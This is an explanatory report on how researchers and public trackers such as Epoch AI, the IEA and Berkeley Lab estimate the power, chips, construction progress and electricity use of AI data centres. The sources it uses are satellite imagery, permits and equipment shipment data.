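# Public Tracking of AI Data Centres, Power and Chips

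## What is an AI infrastructure observatory?

An AI infrastructure observatory is a body or project that repeatedly collects data on the physical equipment behind artificial intelligence and publishes it for people outside the industry. The equipment includes data centres, the specialised chips inside them and the power plants that supply them. Research institutes, energy agencies, campaign groups and small companies run these projects, and usually call them trackers, maps, hubs or databases. Many of their readers have to form a view on a data centre without access to the developer's files.

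Residents near a proposed data centre want to know how it will affect their water supply, electricity bills, night-time noise and house prices, and what jobs and taxes it will bring to the town. Bills, water, noise and property values are common themes in Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a catalogue of local opposition in the United States. Answers can be hard to get. In Bessemer, Alabama, a developer proposed a campus that could become one of the largest electricity users in the state. *Bessemer residents want answers about 4 million square foot data center* (Hedgepeth and Isom, 2025) describes neighbours worried about how little they had been able to learn. Local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, according to the campaign group MediaJustice (2025).

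A grid planner has narrower questions: how many megawatts a project will need, where, from what date, and whether the developer will really build it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, received 519 requests to connect large electricity users in two years, compared with 24 in the year before. Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026), in *An unprecedented data center boom means new challenges for Texas*, put the total at 438,595 megawatts, nine-tenths of it for data centres. ERCOT expects that some of these projects will not be built, but nobody knows how many, so a planner who has the applications still cannot tell which developers will build. People outside ERCOT know even less, because it does not publish detailed information on sites.

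Before voting on a tax break or an efficiency rule, legislators mostly need totals, such as how many data centres the state has, how much electricity they use and how many more are coming. Virginia has the largest data centre market in the world, but according to Piedmont Environmental Council's *Existing and Proposed Data Centers*, it has no public dataset or state-level tracking. The council, a conservation group that campaigns for tighter rules on the industry, made its own map from planning applications, tax records and news reports. Route Fifty's *Local governments race to attract data centers* (2026) still credited the group with filling a gap left by the state. The federal government has done little better. Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) reports that a US Energy Information Administration pilot survey of 50 facilities, published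 in 2021, received 9 responses. In 2024 the same agency began a survey of cryptocurrency mining sites, then stopped and agreed in a federal court filing to destroy the data it had collected.

Much of the missing information exists. The developer has most of it, and the utility, the county planning office and the regulator that licenses backup generators each have some. An observatory collects what is public and estimates the rest.

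### Inside an AI data centre

Epoch AI, a research institute with a database of the largest sites, counts a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they are close together, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run chips specialised for AI. As a rule of thumb, "close" means less than 10 km apart. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates, or chips that companies design themselves, such as Google's TPUs. The largest data centres of any type are called "hyperscale" and are usually run by or for companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

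The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in metal cabinets called racks. Engineers pack AI chips tightly so that the chips can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025.

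A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch loses a little energy as heat, as does each movement of data between processor and memory, and some current leaks even through idle transistors. None of the energy is stored in the result of the calculation, so practically all the electricity that enters the building must leave as heat.

In a modern AI data centre, liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and carries that heat to a separate loop of water, which takes it towards the outside. Operators commonly release the heat in one of two ways. Evaporative cooling towers expose the warm water to the air and let part of it evaporate. Air-cooled chillers blow outside air over refrigerator coils, which saves water but uses more electricity. One vendor cited by the Congressional Research Service says a water-cooled system may need as little as half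 the power of an air-cooled one.

The rest of the site supports the computers with storage, network switches, a substation, batteries for short power cuts and generators, usually diesel, for longer ones. Servers use around 60% of the electricity in modern data centres on average, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, while cooling uses from about 7% at an efficient hyperscale site to over 30% at a less efficient one that a company runs for its own use.

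### Power, energy and computing capacity

Most confusion about data centre figures comes from mixing up capacity and consumption. *Capacity* is the most power a site can draw at once, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). *Consumption* is the electricity it uses over a period, in megawatt-hours (MWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours). Grid planners care a great deal about capacity because the wires must carry the peak, while emissions and fuel use depend on consumption. According to the IEA, traditional data centres draw 10 to 25 MW, and hyperscale AI sites can exceed 100 MW.

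Trackers also need to specify what a capacity figure covers. *IT power* is the power that servers, storage and network switches draw. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Two trackers can both be correct if one lists a site at 100 MW of IT power and the other lists it at 120 MW of total facility power.

*Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) connects these two measures. It is the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy used by its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.2 means that every 100 units for computing require another 20 for everything else. A very small data centre may have a PUE of 2. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes ordinary PUE, which is an average over some period, from "peak PUE", which is total power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Peak PUE should be slightly higher because cooling uses the most power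 on hot days. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

PUE does not measure how power is used inside the IT equipment, where much of it never reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that IT equipment as a whole draws about 1.74 times as much power as the AI chips alone, based on the specifications of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. At a peak PUE of 1.2, about 83 of every 100 watts entering the site reach the IT equipment and about 48 reach the chips. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) also puts the chips' share at less than half.

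Suppose that a site has 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2, and runs all year at 70% load:

- Average IT draw: 100 MW × 0.70 = 70 MW
- Average draw of the whole facility: 70 MW × 1.2 = 84 MW
- Consumption over a year: 84 MW × 8,760 hours = **735,840 MWh**, or about 0.74 TWh

The load affects the result as much as any other factor in the calculation. Epoch AI estimates that average use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because chips stand idle at times and equipment needs maintenance. The same site would use about 631,000 MWh a year at 60% load and about 841,000 MWh at 80%. Multiplying the full 120 MW by the hours in a year gives 1,051,200 MWh, 43% more than the figure for 70% load.

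News reports often convert such numbers into equivalent numbers of homes, and the conversions vary widely. The site in the example uses about as much electricity as 70,000 average US households, based on the Congressional Research Service's figure of 10,566 kilowatt-hours a year per household. For a continuous 100 MW, the Congressional Research Service gives roughly 80,000 households and the IEA gives 100,000. Foxhall and colleagues equate a planned Texas campus of 11,000 MW with 2.75 million homes, or only 25,000 homes per 100 MW. Their ratio implies 4 kilowatts per home, over three times the average US household's draw across the year, so it probably reflects peak demand. Comparisons with homes are safest when the original megawatts or megawatt-hours are given too.

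None of these units measures computing. Newer chips do more work per watt, so trackers express computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the performance of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To calculate a site's total, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, and divides by the H100's rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

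Data centres can rank differently by power and by computing capacity. In Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana has the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, and its chips amount to 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has less power, at 946 MW, but 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 50% more per megawatt. H100-equivalents are based on the chips' rated peak performance and do not account for how heavily the chips are used or how much memory they have.

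### How an observatory differs from other sources

The word "repeatedly" in the definition excludes one-off studies. The IEA has produced both kinds of work. It published a special report, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025 and later opened the *Energy and AI Observatory*, whose data it undertakes to update regularly. Updating matters because plans change. Epoch AI noted that the developer Crusoe had cut its Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four, and a study completed before the cut would still show seven. Repetition also lets a tracker widen its *coverage*, the share of what exists that its database has recorded. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 American sites, which has since grown to 96 sites in several countries. Even so, Epoch AI estimated its coverage in December 2026 at 46% of the world's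 AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

Companies also publish regular sustainability reports, but they are writing about themselves and decide much of what goes in. The figures often cover the whole firm. For example, Google's data centres had an average PUE of 1.09 in 2025, but someone who wants to know about the one next door needs *facility-level data*, meaning figures for a single named site. Some companies volunteer such data. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of GPUs at the Abilene, Texas, campus it is building for OpenAI's use, and Epoch AI lists that report among its sources.

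Private market databases can track individual sites in as much detail as any public tracker. Cleanview and Data Center Map compile data on operating and planned data centres and sell it, so a resident who has not paid cannot check the entries. Private data can still feed a public tracker. Journalists at the Texas Tribune bought data from both companies, removed the duplicates, added sites from their own reporting and published a map that anyone could use. Some observatories also sell alerts or advice, which is relevant to their independence but does not change the data they publish for free.

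### The main kinds

Observatories differ in what they count. Epoch AI counts individual sites. The IEA works mainly at the level of countries and regions, and covers all types of data centre. Global Energy Monitor, an organisation that catalogues energy projects worldwide, records individual generating units at oil and gas plants and updates the list each January and July. Data Center Watch counts opposition groups, as well as projects that developers have withdrawn, authorities have refused or disputes have delayed. Civitar's *Data center map with free, cited impact reports* lets users pick a data centre and get a briefing on its surroundings, drawn from public records. Civitar contrasts this with industry directories, which help companies find sites and rent server space.

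| Kind | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Site database | Epoch AI | Power, computing capacity, cost and construction progress of large AI data centres |
| Energy statistics | IEA | Electricity consumption of data centres, by region |
| Power plant tracker | Global Energy Monitor | Owner, status, type and location of each oil or gas unit |
| Count of local opposition | Data Center Watch | Organised opposition, and projects blocked or delayed |
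| Map for residents | Civitar | Water, noise, air and other local conditions around US data centres |

They also differ in when a project qualifies. The Piedmont Environmental Council maps land in Virginia once a developer or local government markets it as a data centre site. Epoch AI waits until construction has begun and completion looks likely. A project could therefore be on the first list for years before it appears on the second, and the two will give very different impressions of the *pipeline*, the projects announced, in planning or under construction but not yet operating.

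Figures from different kinds of tracker cannot be added together, either. A campus with its own gas plant can appear in Epoch AI's database as a site and in Global Energy Monitor's as a set of generating units. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) counts a plant as tied to data centres if they are to be its main customers. The plant may be dedicated to them or *behind the meter*, which means that it is at or next to the site and supplies it without using the public grid. The plant's capacity is a poor measure of the site's demand because, according to the IEA, reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, to allow for breakdowns and swings in load. The 120 MW facility in the worked example would need a plant of 156 to 204 MW if it ran on its own gas power.

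## How can outsiders measure a data centre from satellite images and permits?

Most large AI sites keep their cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Since nearly all the electricity a site uses becomes heat, an analyst can use the equipment's cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI built much of its database on this reasoning. Its researchers find a site, study images, permits and company statements, enter the data into a few simple models, and compare the results.

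### Finding the site

Epoch AI's researchers get leads on data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media, other databases and their older list of GPU clusters. The New York Times, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They found some other sites by accident, including new Amazon and Microsoft buildings they came across while searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre.

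A lead may name only a city or county. In Mississippi, the researchers searched all of Madison County on Google Earth for large areas of freshly cleared land, then zoomed in on buildings that could be data centres. The buildings matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. When such a search fails, they use AI tools to look for documents that contain an address. Epoch AI now has a street address for 82 of its 96 sites.

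Epoch AI gives priority to sites with the most computing capacity, but uses a lower threshold outside the United States to balance the coverage. It mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

### Reading the images

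Seen from above, a data centre is a very large building with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for three features around the building that together mark it as a modern AI data centre:

- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. Cooling towers have a few large fans. Air-cooled chillers have many small ones: at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each chiller has 24.
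- Backup generators, usually diesel, which look like narrow boxes in a row along the side of the building. They have no fans on top, though their exhaust stacks may be visible.
- A substation, which in the United States usually looks like a grey slab with boxes, metal frames and cables on it. In China, operators often put a building over the substation, and the cables may be the only clue.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in 2026, describes a professional imagery analyst's simple way to rule out warehouses. A large building is probably not a data centre if only trucks and loading areas line its edges. The Federation, an American research organisation, also uses satellite images to study nuclear sites. The analyst had worked on Epoch AI's database too, so the paper and the database share some evidence. The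 analyst warns that a substation next to a data centre may serve somebody else, and that a site may have no power plant of its own because its electricity comes from far away.

How much of this an analyst can see depends on the image.

| Source | Pixel size | Cost | What an analyst can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission | 10 m | Free | Land clearing, new roads, outlines of buildings |
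| Google Earth | Varies | Free, but often months old | Foundations, roofs, larger equipment |
| Commercial satellites, such as those of Airbus and Vantor | 50 cm or finer | About $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre | Substations, generators and cooling towers; at 30 cm or finer, the number of fans on each chiller |

Free Sentinel-2 images are too coarse for counting equipment, but new ones arrive often. Epoch AI uses them to date when land clearing starts and when buildings appear. To count fans, it buys high-resolution images or pays for a satellite to take new ones. A single recent image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and cloud or smoke can hide the site when the image is taken.

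### Permits and company statements

Satellite images show what a developer has already built, and permits add what it plans to build. Air-quality permits are especially useful because almost every data centre has diesel backup generators, which pollute the air. The permit application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Developers often size their generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total power gives an estimate of the site's capacity. This estimate is becoming less reliable at the largest AI data centres, where some developers install far less backup power than the site can draw.

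Gas turbines need air permits as well. Applications can also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the owner. For Abilene, Epoch AI used an application with blueprints of the first two buildings, and for Crusoe's Goodnight site it used a tax relief agreement with the local authorities.

Companies also volunteer information, as Crusoe did for Abilene. The grid operator MISO has reported large new loads in its region, and Elon Musk has posted about the two Colossus data centres in Memphis. Such statements do not always specify whether a figure is for IT power or for the whole facility. The 1.4 GW that the developer Vantage reports for its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, for example, is IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the project's American sites, converts this to about 2 GW of total power, because the summers are hot and the campus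 will use cooling that saves water but needs more electricity.

### From fans to megawatts

To estimate the capacity of a cooling unit, Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of products and looked for relationships between their visible features and the heat they can remove. For an air-cooled chiller, the model uses the number of fans. A separate model covers cooling towers, and the features that matter across the different types include the diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

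- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The "cooling overhead" accounts for the heat that cooling equipment removes from power supplies and lighting. Total cooling capacity should therefore be somewhat higher than IT power and somewhat lower than total facility power.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the first step at work. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. Epoch AI could check the result because a permit document lists the towers' nominal water flow, 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

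- 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 tons × 4,396 W = **211.7 MW**

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, 210.5 MW is the heat that the towers can remove, and the computers draw much less. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists 79 MW of IT power for each building. The towers' capacity is 2.7 times as high, which is far too large a gap for lighting and power supplies to explain. The entry does not give a reason for the difference.

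Spare cooling towers may be part of the answer. Google has similar buildings in nearby Council Bluffs, Iowa, each also with seven towers and an estimated 79 MW. In January 2026, water vapour was rising from five of the seven towers at each of two buildings, which Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* interprets as a sign that both were running close to full capacity. Yet five towers of the Omaha size could remove about 150 MW. The commercial tracker Cleanview lists 87 MW for one of the Omaha buildings, which supports the lower figure. The permit therefore confirms that Epoch AI can work out cooling capacity from fan size, but at Omaha that capacity alone would have greatly overstated the computers' power.

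### From megawatts to chips and dollars

If a company discloses how many chips a site holds, Epoch AI can calculate the IT power without looking at the cooling:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes a share of the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it less often, because few companies publish chip numbers. Usually it has to work in the other direction, from power to chips, and then to computing capacity and cost:

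- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit speed of one chip ÷ that of an H100
- Capital cost = IT power in gigawatts × $38 billion

The server overhead is the ratio of a server's total power to the power of its AI chips alone. The second formula can easily give a result that is wrong by a factor of two, because Nvidia's data sheets normally give a chip's speed "with sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the arithmetic, which doubles the figure. Epoch AI halves it because, as far as its researchers know, most companies do not use sparsity when they train leading models.

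Building 1 at Abilene, for example, has about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Crusoe. Its IT power is 103 MW, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including the other equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the building's computing capacity at 127,000 H100-equivalents, or about two and a half H100s per chip. The cost formula gives $3.9 billion.

Of the $38 billion per gigawatt, $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. Epoch AI used $44 billion when it launched the database in 2025, but that was per gigawatt of server power. Dividing it by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, so the estimate has hardly changed. Epoch AI applies the same estimate to every site, whatever the owner paid for chips or labour, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of any single data centre.

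Calculating computing capacity also requires a guess about which chips are inside. Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset of which companies own which chips, and assumes that a company installs its chips about three months after buying them. For instance, it would expect a Google site that opened in early 2026 to hold a mixture of two generations of Google's own chips. Some of the ownership figures come from the data centre estimates, so using them here could make the reasoning circular. Epoch AI says that it uses only the independent figures.

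A wrong guess about which chips a site uses can greatly change its estimated computing capacity, even when its estimated power barely changes. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimate of the mix of chips at Huawei's site in Wuhu, China. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's automatic log of changes, shows the site's estimated computing capacity falling from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimated power fell from 199 to 197 MW. The database marks every chip type and chip count as either a company disclosure or an estimate, and readers who care about computing capacity should check which it is.

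### Settling on a figure for Abilene

Epoch AI can compare several sources for many sites. At Abilene, it had six figures for each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others came from its cooling and chip models. Rather than take an average, the researchers chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, which they considered the most trustworthy and consistent value. For all eight buildings, that gives a total of about 1,180 MW, within a range of about 1,110 to 1,520 MW.

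On an earnings call in September 2026, an executive at Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, said that six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is 103 MW per building, the same IT power that Crusoe had reported earlier. Epoch AI then lowered its estimate of the whole site's IT power from 843 to 824 MW. At the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI usually assumes for such sites, each building would draw 144 MW in total, about 2% below the figure Epoch AI had chosen. Oracle and Crusoe are partners in the project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a meter reading, but it makes the top of the original range look unlikely.

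### Telling whether a building is running

Epoch AI has had more trouble estimating opening dates than capacity at Abilene. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in a satellite image from 24 March 2026. Epoch AI's 17 April survey of the Stargate sites counted four buildings as operational and put the site's current capacity at 0.6 GW. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was in operation, which meant that only two buildings were running. Epoch AI corrected the entry that day, according to its *Changelog*, and moved the opening of the other two to late May. Its estimate of each building's power was right, but it had counted twice as many buildings as were running, because an image of a finished building does not show whether the servers are in place.

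In satellite images, trucks and scattered equipment suggest that construction is continuing, and neatly parked cars suggest that staff have moved in. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, the researchers also looked for coloured smears over the cooling fans. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so only a turning fan leaves a coloured trace. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these traces as part of its evidence that three buildings are operational. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the campus's computing capacity at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2. This estimate includes a reduction because only about 76% of the racks in the area were reportedly in use. Companies in China disclose little about their sites, so satellite images may be the best evidence available.

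Drones can get closer than satellites, and Epoch AI sometimes uses their video and thermal images to judge whether a site is operating and to identify its cooling and power equipment. It lists drone images among its sources for Abilene. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* also lists them for a Microsoft site in Georgia.

Some opening dates are extrapolations. Epoch AI lists all 824 MW at Abilene as operational since 1 November 2026, but Oracle's statement covers only 618 MW. The other 206 MW is in Building 8, which looked about as advanced in March as Building 3 had the previous September, so the researchers allowed it the same seven months to open. They assumed that Building 3 opened in April, but the same entry elsewhere gives its estimated opening date as 23 May, which would move Building 8's opening to late November.

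### How accurate are the estimates?

Specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on its operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large when it has identified the equipment correctly. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exact. In other cases it compared the model's results with another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of that value. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. So if Epoch AI lists a site at 100 MW, there is about a one in five chance that the real figure is below 71 MW or above 140 MW.

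The range of 77% to 118% probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI found larger errors at first and then tuned the model, partly with the same reference data. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, and only two cases have known cooling capacity, which is very few for a database of 96 sites. A stricter test would use sites that were not used in the tuning.

Epoch AI links each entry to a spreadsheet with its calculations, so outsiders can check them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also uses satellite images to model data centres, sells its results to companies instead.

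### Where the method fails

The most serious error that Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying the type of cooling. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the researchers used their model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled, and dry cooling removes much less heat than an evaporative tower of similar size. According to notes on the site by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, "over 90%" of the facility uses dry cooling.

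Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the mistaken result. The researchers no longer list the cooling model among their methods for the site and instead use company disclosures, official filings and information about chips. The new figure is plausible because, with a peak PUE of 1.2, it comes to 443 MW in total, close to the 450 MW Microsoft project that Lockwood judged the site to be from photographs.

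The researchers caught this mistake because the answer was absurd, but they might have missed a similar one that changed the result by 30%. Some sites mix types of cooling equipment, which makes identification harder. Epoch AI's *Google Red Oak* describes a Texas data centre where one building has dry coolers and another has Google's usual evaporative towers.

Forecasts add another source of error, because developers change their plans. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would reach 3.3 GW in late 2027 with four buildings, but described this estimate as more speculative than most. By May 2026, satellite images showed earthworks for a new layout with eleven buildings. Epoch AI now expects 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW in total with the same PUE. The comparison in the title is also uncertain,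 because it seems to set the site's full capacity against the average of 2.4 GW that Los Angeles used in 2023. At the 60% to 80% load that Epoch AI considers typical, a 3.3 GW site would average between 2.0 and 2.6 GW, which could be less or more than the city's average.

Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. The cooling model does not cover them, so Epoch AI has to rely on other evidence. This is a significant gap because Amazon owns the site with the most IT power in the database. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

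Permits are not always available either. Local governments in the United States differ in what they publish, and the differences between countries are even greater. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also notes this limitation. Without permits, the researchers know much less about a site's future, especially before construction starts.

Even a perfect estimate of a building's power would not show who uses its computers. AI companies rent much of their computing capacity from cloud providers, and the arrangements for each site are often secret. Epoch AI names an owner of the chips for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for 71, and labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative". In October 2026, it named Meta as both owner and user of the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and labelled both "speculative". Epoch AI can also misjudge what a building is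 for. In April 2026, an industry expert told its researchers that one of the tent-like buildings at Meta's Prometheus site was not for AI and that five other buildings there did not hold the chips they had assumed. The researchers cut the site's projected capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

### Two case studies from the Federation of American Scientists

Epoch AI mainly wants to know how large a site is. The Federation of American Scientists asked whether companies' announcements match what is on the ground, and its analyst tested this at a site in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, which supports the claim.

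On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised that the data centre would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was giving December 2026 for the "initial project phase". The analyst considers the later date much more realistic, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening.

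The other case study covers the first Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the analyst tried to estimate a substation's capacity from its size. The local utility had labelled one substation on a satellite image as 150 MW. A new substation nearby was about as large, so the analyst inferred that it could supply about the same. The utility later said the new substation would provide an additional 150 MW, which supported the estimate, although the one used for comparison was supplying 142 MW. The method depended on the utility having published a figure for a similar substation nearby.

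The analyst also counted gas turbines at Colossus. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35, when the company had sought permits for 15. A satellite image from October showed 12. Counting equipment is one of the simplest uses of such images because it doesn't require a model of what the equipment can do.

Epoch AI's models gave a less precise result for the same site. According to the Federation, they estimated Colossus's capacity at roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The analyst calls such estimates "broad and highly variable", whereas Epoch AI wrote when it launched its database that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". The margins are narrow where researchers have permits and company figures to compare, as at Abilene, and wide where they have to rely on cooling equipment, especially at a site like Colossus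 that uses both towers and chillers.

The two also differ on how much can be learned from images of a finished site. The Federation's analyst thinks images are better for tracking construction than operations, and says that parked cars show only that staff are probably present. Epoch AI uses cars as evidence that a site is operating, but normally alongside other signs. At Abilene in March 2026, fewer cars stood beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the two buildings that were running, which would have been a useful warning that 3 and 4 were not.

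Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are more sceptical. In late 2024 they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them what type of chips a site has, how many there are or how much power they consume. The Federation's analyst agrees that images cannot show chips indoors, but argues that they are good evidence of construction progress and can support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's revision at Wuhu fits this view quite well, as it left the power estimate almost unchanged but nearly halved the estimate of computing capacity. To learn more about the interior, the analyst suggests photographing a building before it has a roof, when the foundations may show how many rows of racks it will hold.

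Thermal satellites could help show whether a site is running. They detect heat instead of reflected sunlight, and the Federation's analyst expects that warm walls and roofs, chillers and substations could all show up. The company SatVu launched one, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. Its pixels are 3.5 metres wide at best, too coarse to count the fans on a chiller but probably fine enough to tell a warm building from a cold one next to it.

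## Why do estimates of electricity and water use differ?

Satellite images and permits show how much power a data centre can draw, but its annual electricity use depends on how heavily its machines are used, which operators rarely publish. Researchers mainly estimate annual use by working from equipment shipments, modelling whole regions or adding up known sites. For the United States in 2024, these estimates are fairly close when they cover the same buildings. Estimates differ much more for 2030, and for emissions and water, where an accounting choice can nearly halve the total even when electricity use is unchanged.

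### Counting the equipment

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, starts from sales of servers and chips. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated consumption up to 2023. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, kept the method but used newer data and extended the forecast to 2030. The calculation has four steps:

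1. Take the number of servers and AI chips shipped each year, mostly from market research firms.
2. Work out how many are still in service, assuming that an AI chip lasts five years.
3. Multiply each type of server by its average power draw.
4. Add storage, networking and cooling, using simulations of cooling systems for different kinds of data centre and different locations.

The third step is the hardest, because a server seldom draws the maximum power on its label. Its average power draw depends on its idle power and its *utilisation*, the share of its computing capacity in use. For 2030, the laboratory assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power. It assumes 80% utilisation for servers that train AI models and 20% for those that answer users' requests (inference).

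Suppose that power rises in a straight line from idle to maximum. An inference server rated at 10 kilowatts would then average 3.6 kilowatts. If idle power and utilisation were both 30%, the same server would average 5.1 kilowatts, or 42% more. The laboratory tested this change and several others:

| Scenario | Difference from the reference case | US data centres in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | None | 649 TWh |
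| Fewer chips | 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 TWh |
| Shorter life | AI chips last four years | 590 TWh |
| More custom chips | 15% more chips of the kind that Google and others design themselves | 664 TWh |
| Busier inference | Idle power and utilisation of inference servers both 30% | 782 TWh |
| Every assumption low, or every one high | All the changes above, with wider ranges for some | 521 or 843 TWh |

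The reference case is 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. All three percentages assume total US demand of about 5,500 TWh, a forecast from the body that oversees the grid's reliability. Assuming busier inference servers adds 133 TWh, far more than any other single change. Companies that run the servers know their idle power and utilisation, so disclosing these figures could narrow this part of the range quite quickly.

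Even the figures for past years are estimates. Smith and colleagues put consumption in 2024 at 192 TWh, or 4.7% of the US total. That is at the low end of the range in the laboratory's previous report, mainly because the data suppliers had lowered their counts of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 and the laboratory had changed its assumptions about inference. The method is also of little use for studying a particular place, because a shipment record does not show which building a chip went to or whether it is still uninstalled while the site waits for a grid connection.

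### Modelling the world

The IEA also builds its estimates up from equipment, but for every region of the world. Its report *Energy and AI* put data centres' global electricity consumption at 415 TWh in 2024. The IEA expected demand from data centres designed for AI to more than quadruple by 2030.

According to a summary by Columbia Business School, the IEA projected that electricity use by all data centres would grow between 2024 and 2030 by 240 TWh (130%) in the United States, 175 TWh (170%) in China and 45 TWh (70%) in Europe. Dividing each increase by its percentage gives 2024 use of about 185 TWh in the United States, 103 TWh in China and 64 TWh in Europe. The US figure is only 4% below Berkeley Lab's for the same year.

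The two forecasts for 2030 are much further apart. The IEA's figures give about 425 TWh for the United States (185 plus 240), which is below Berkeley Lab's lowest scenario. Berkeley Lab's reference case passes that level by 2028, when US data centres use 464 TWh. The most likely reason for the gap is timing, since a forecast of data centre demand can go out of date within a year. The IEA published its forecast in April 2025, while Berkeley Lab had shipment data up to November of that year, by which time companies had ordered many more chips.

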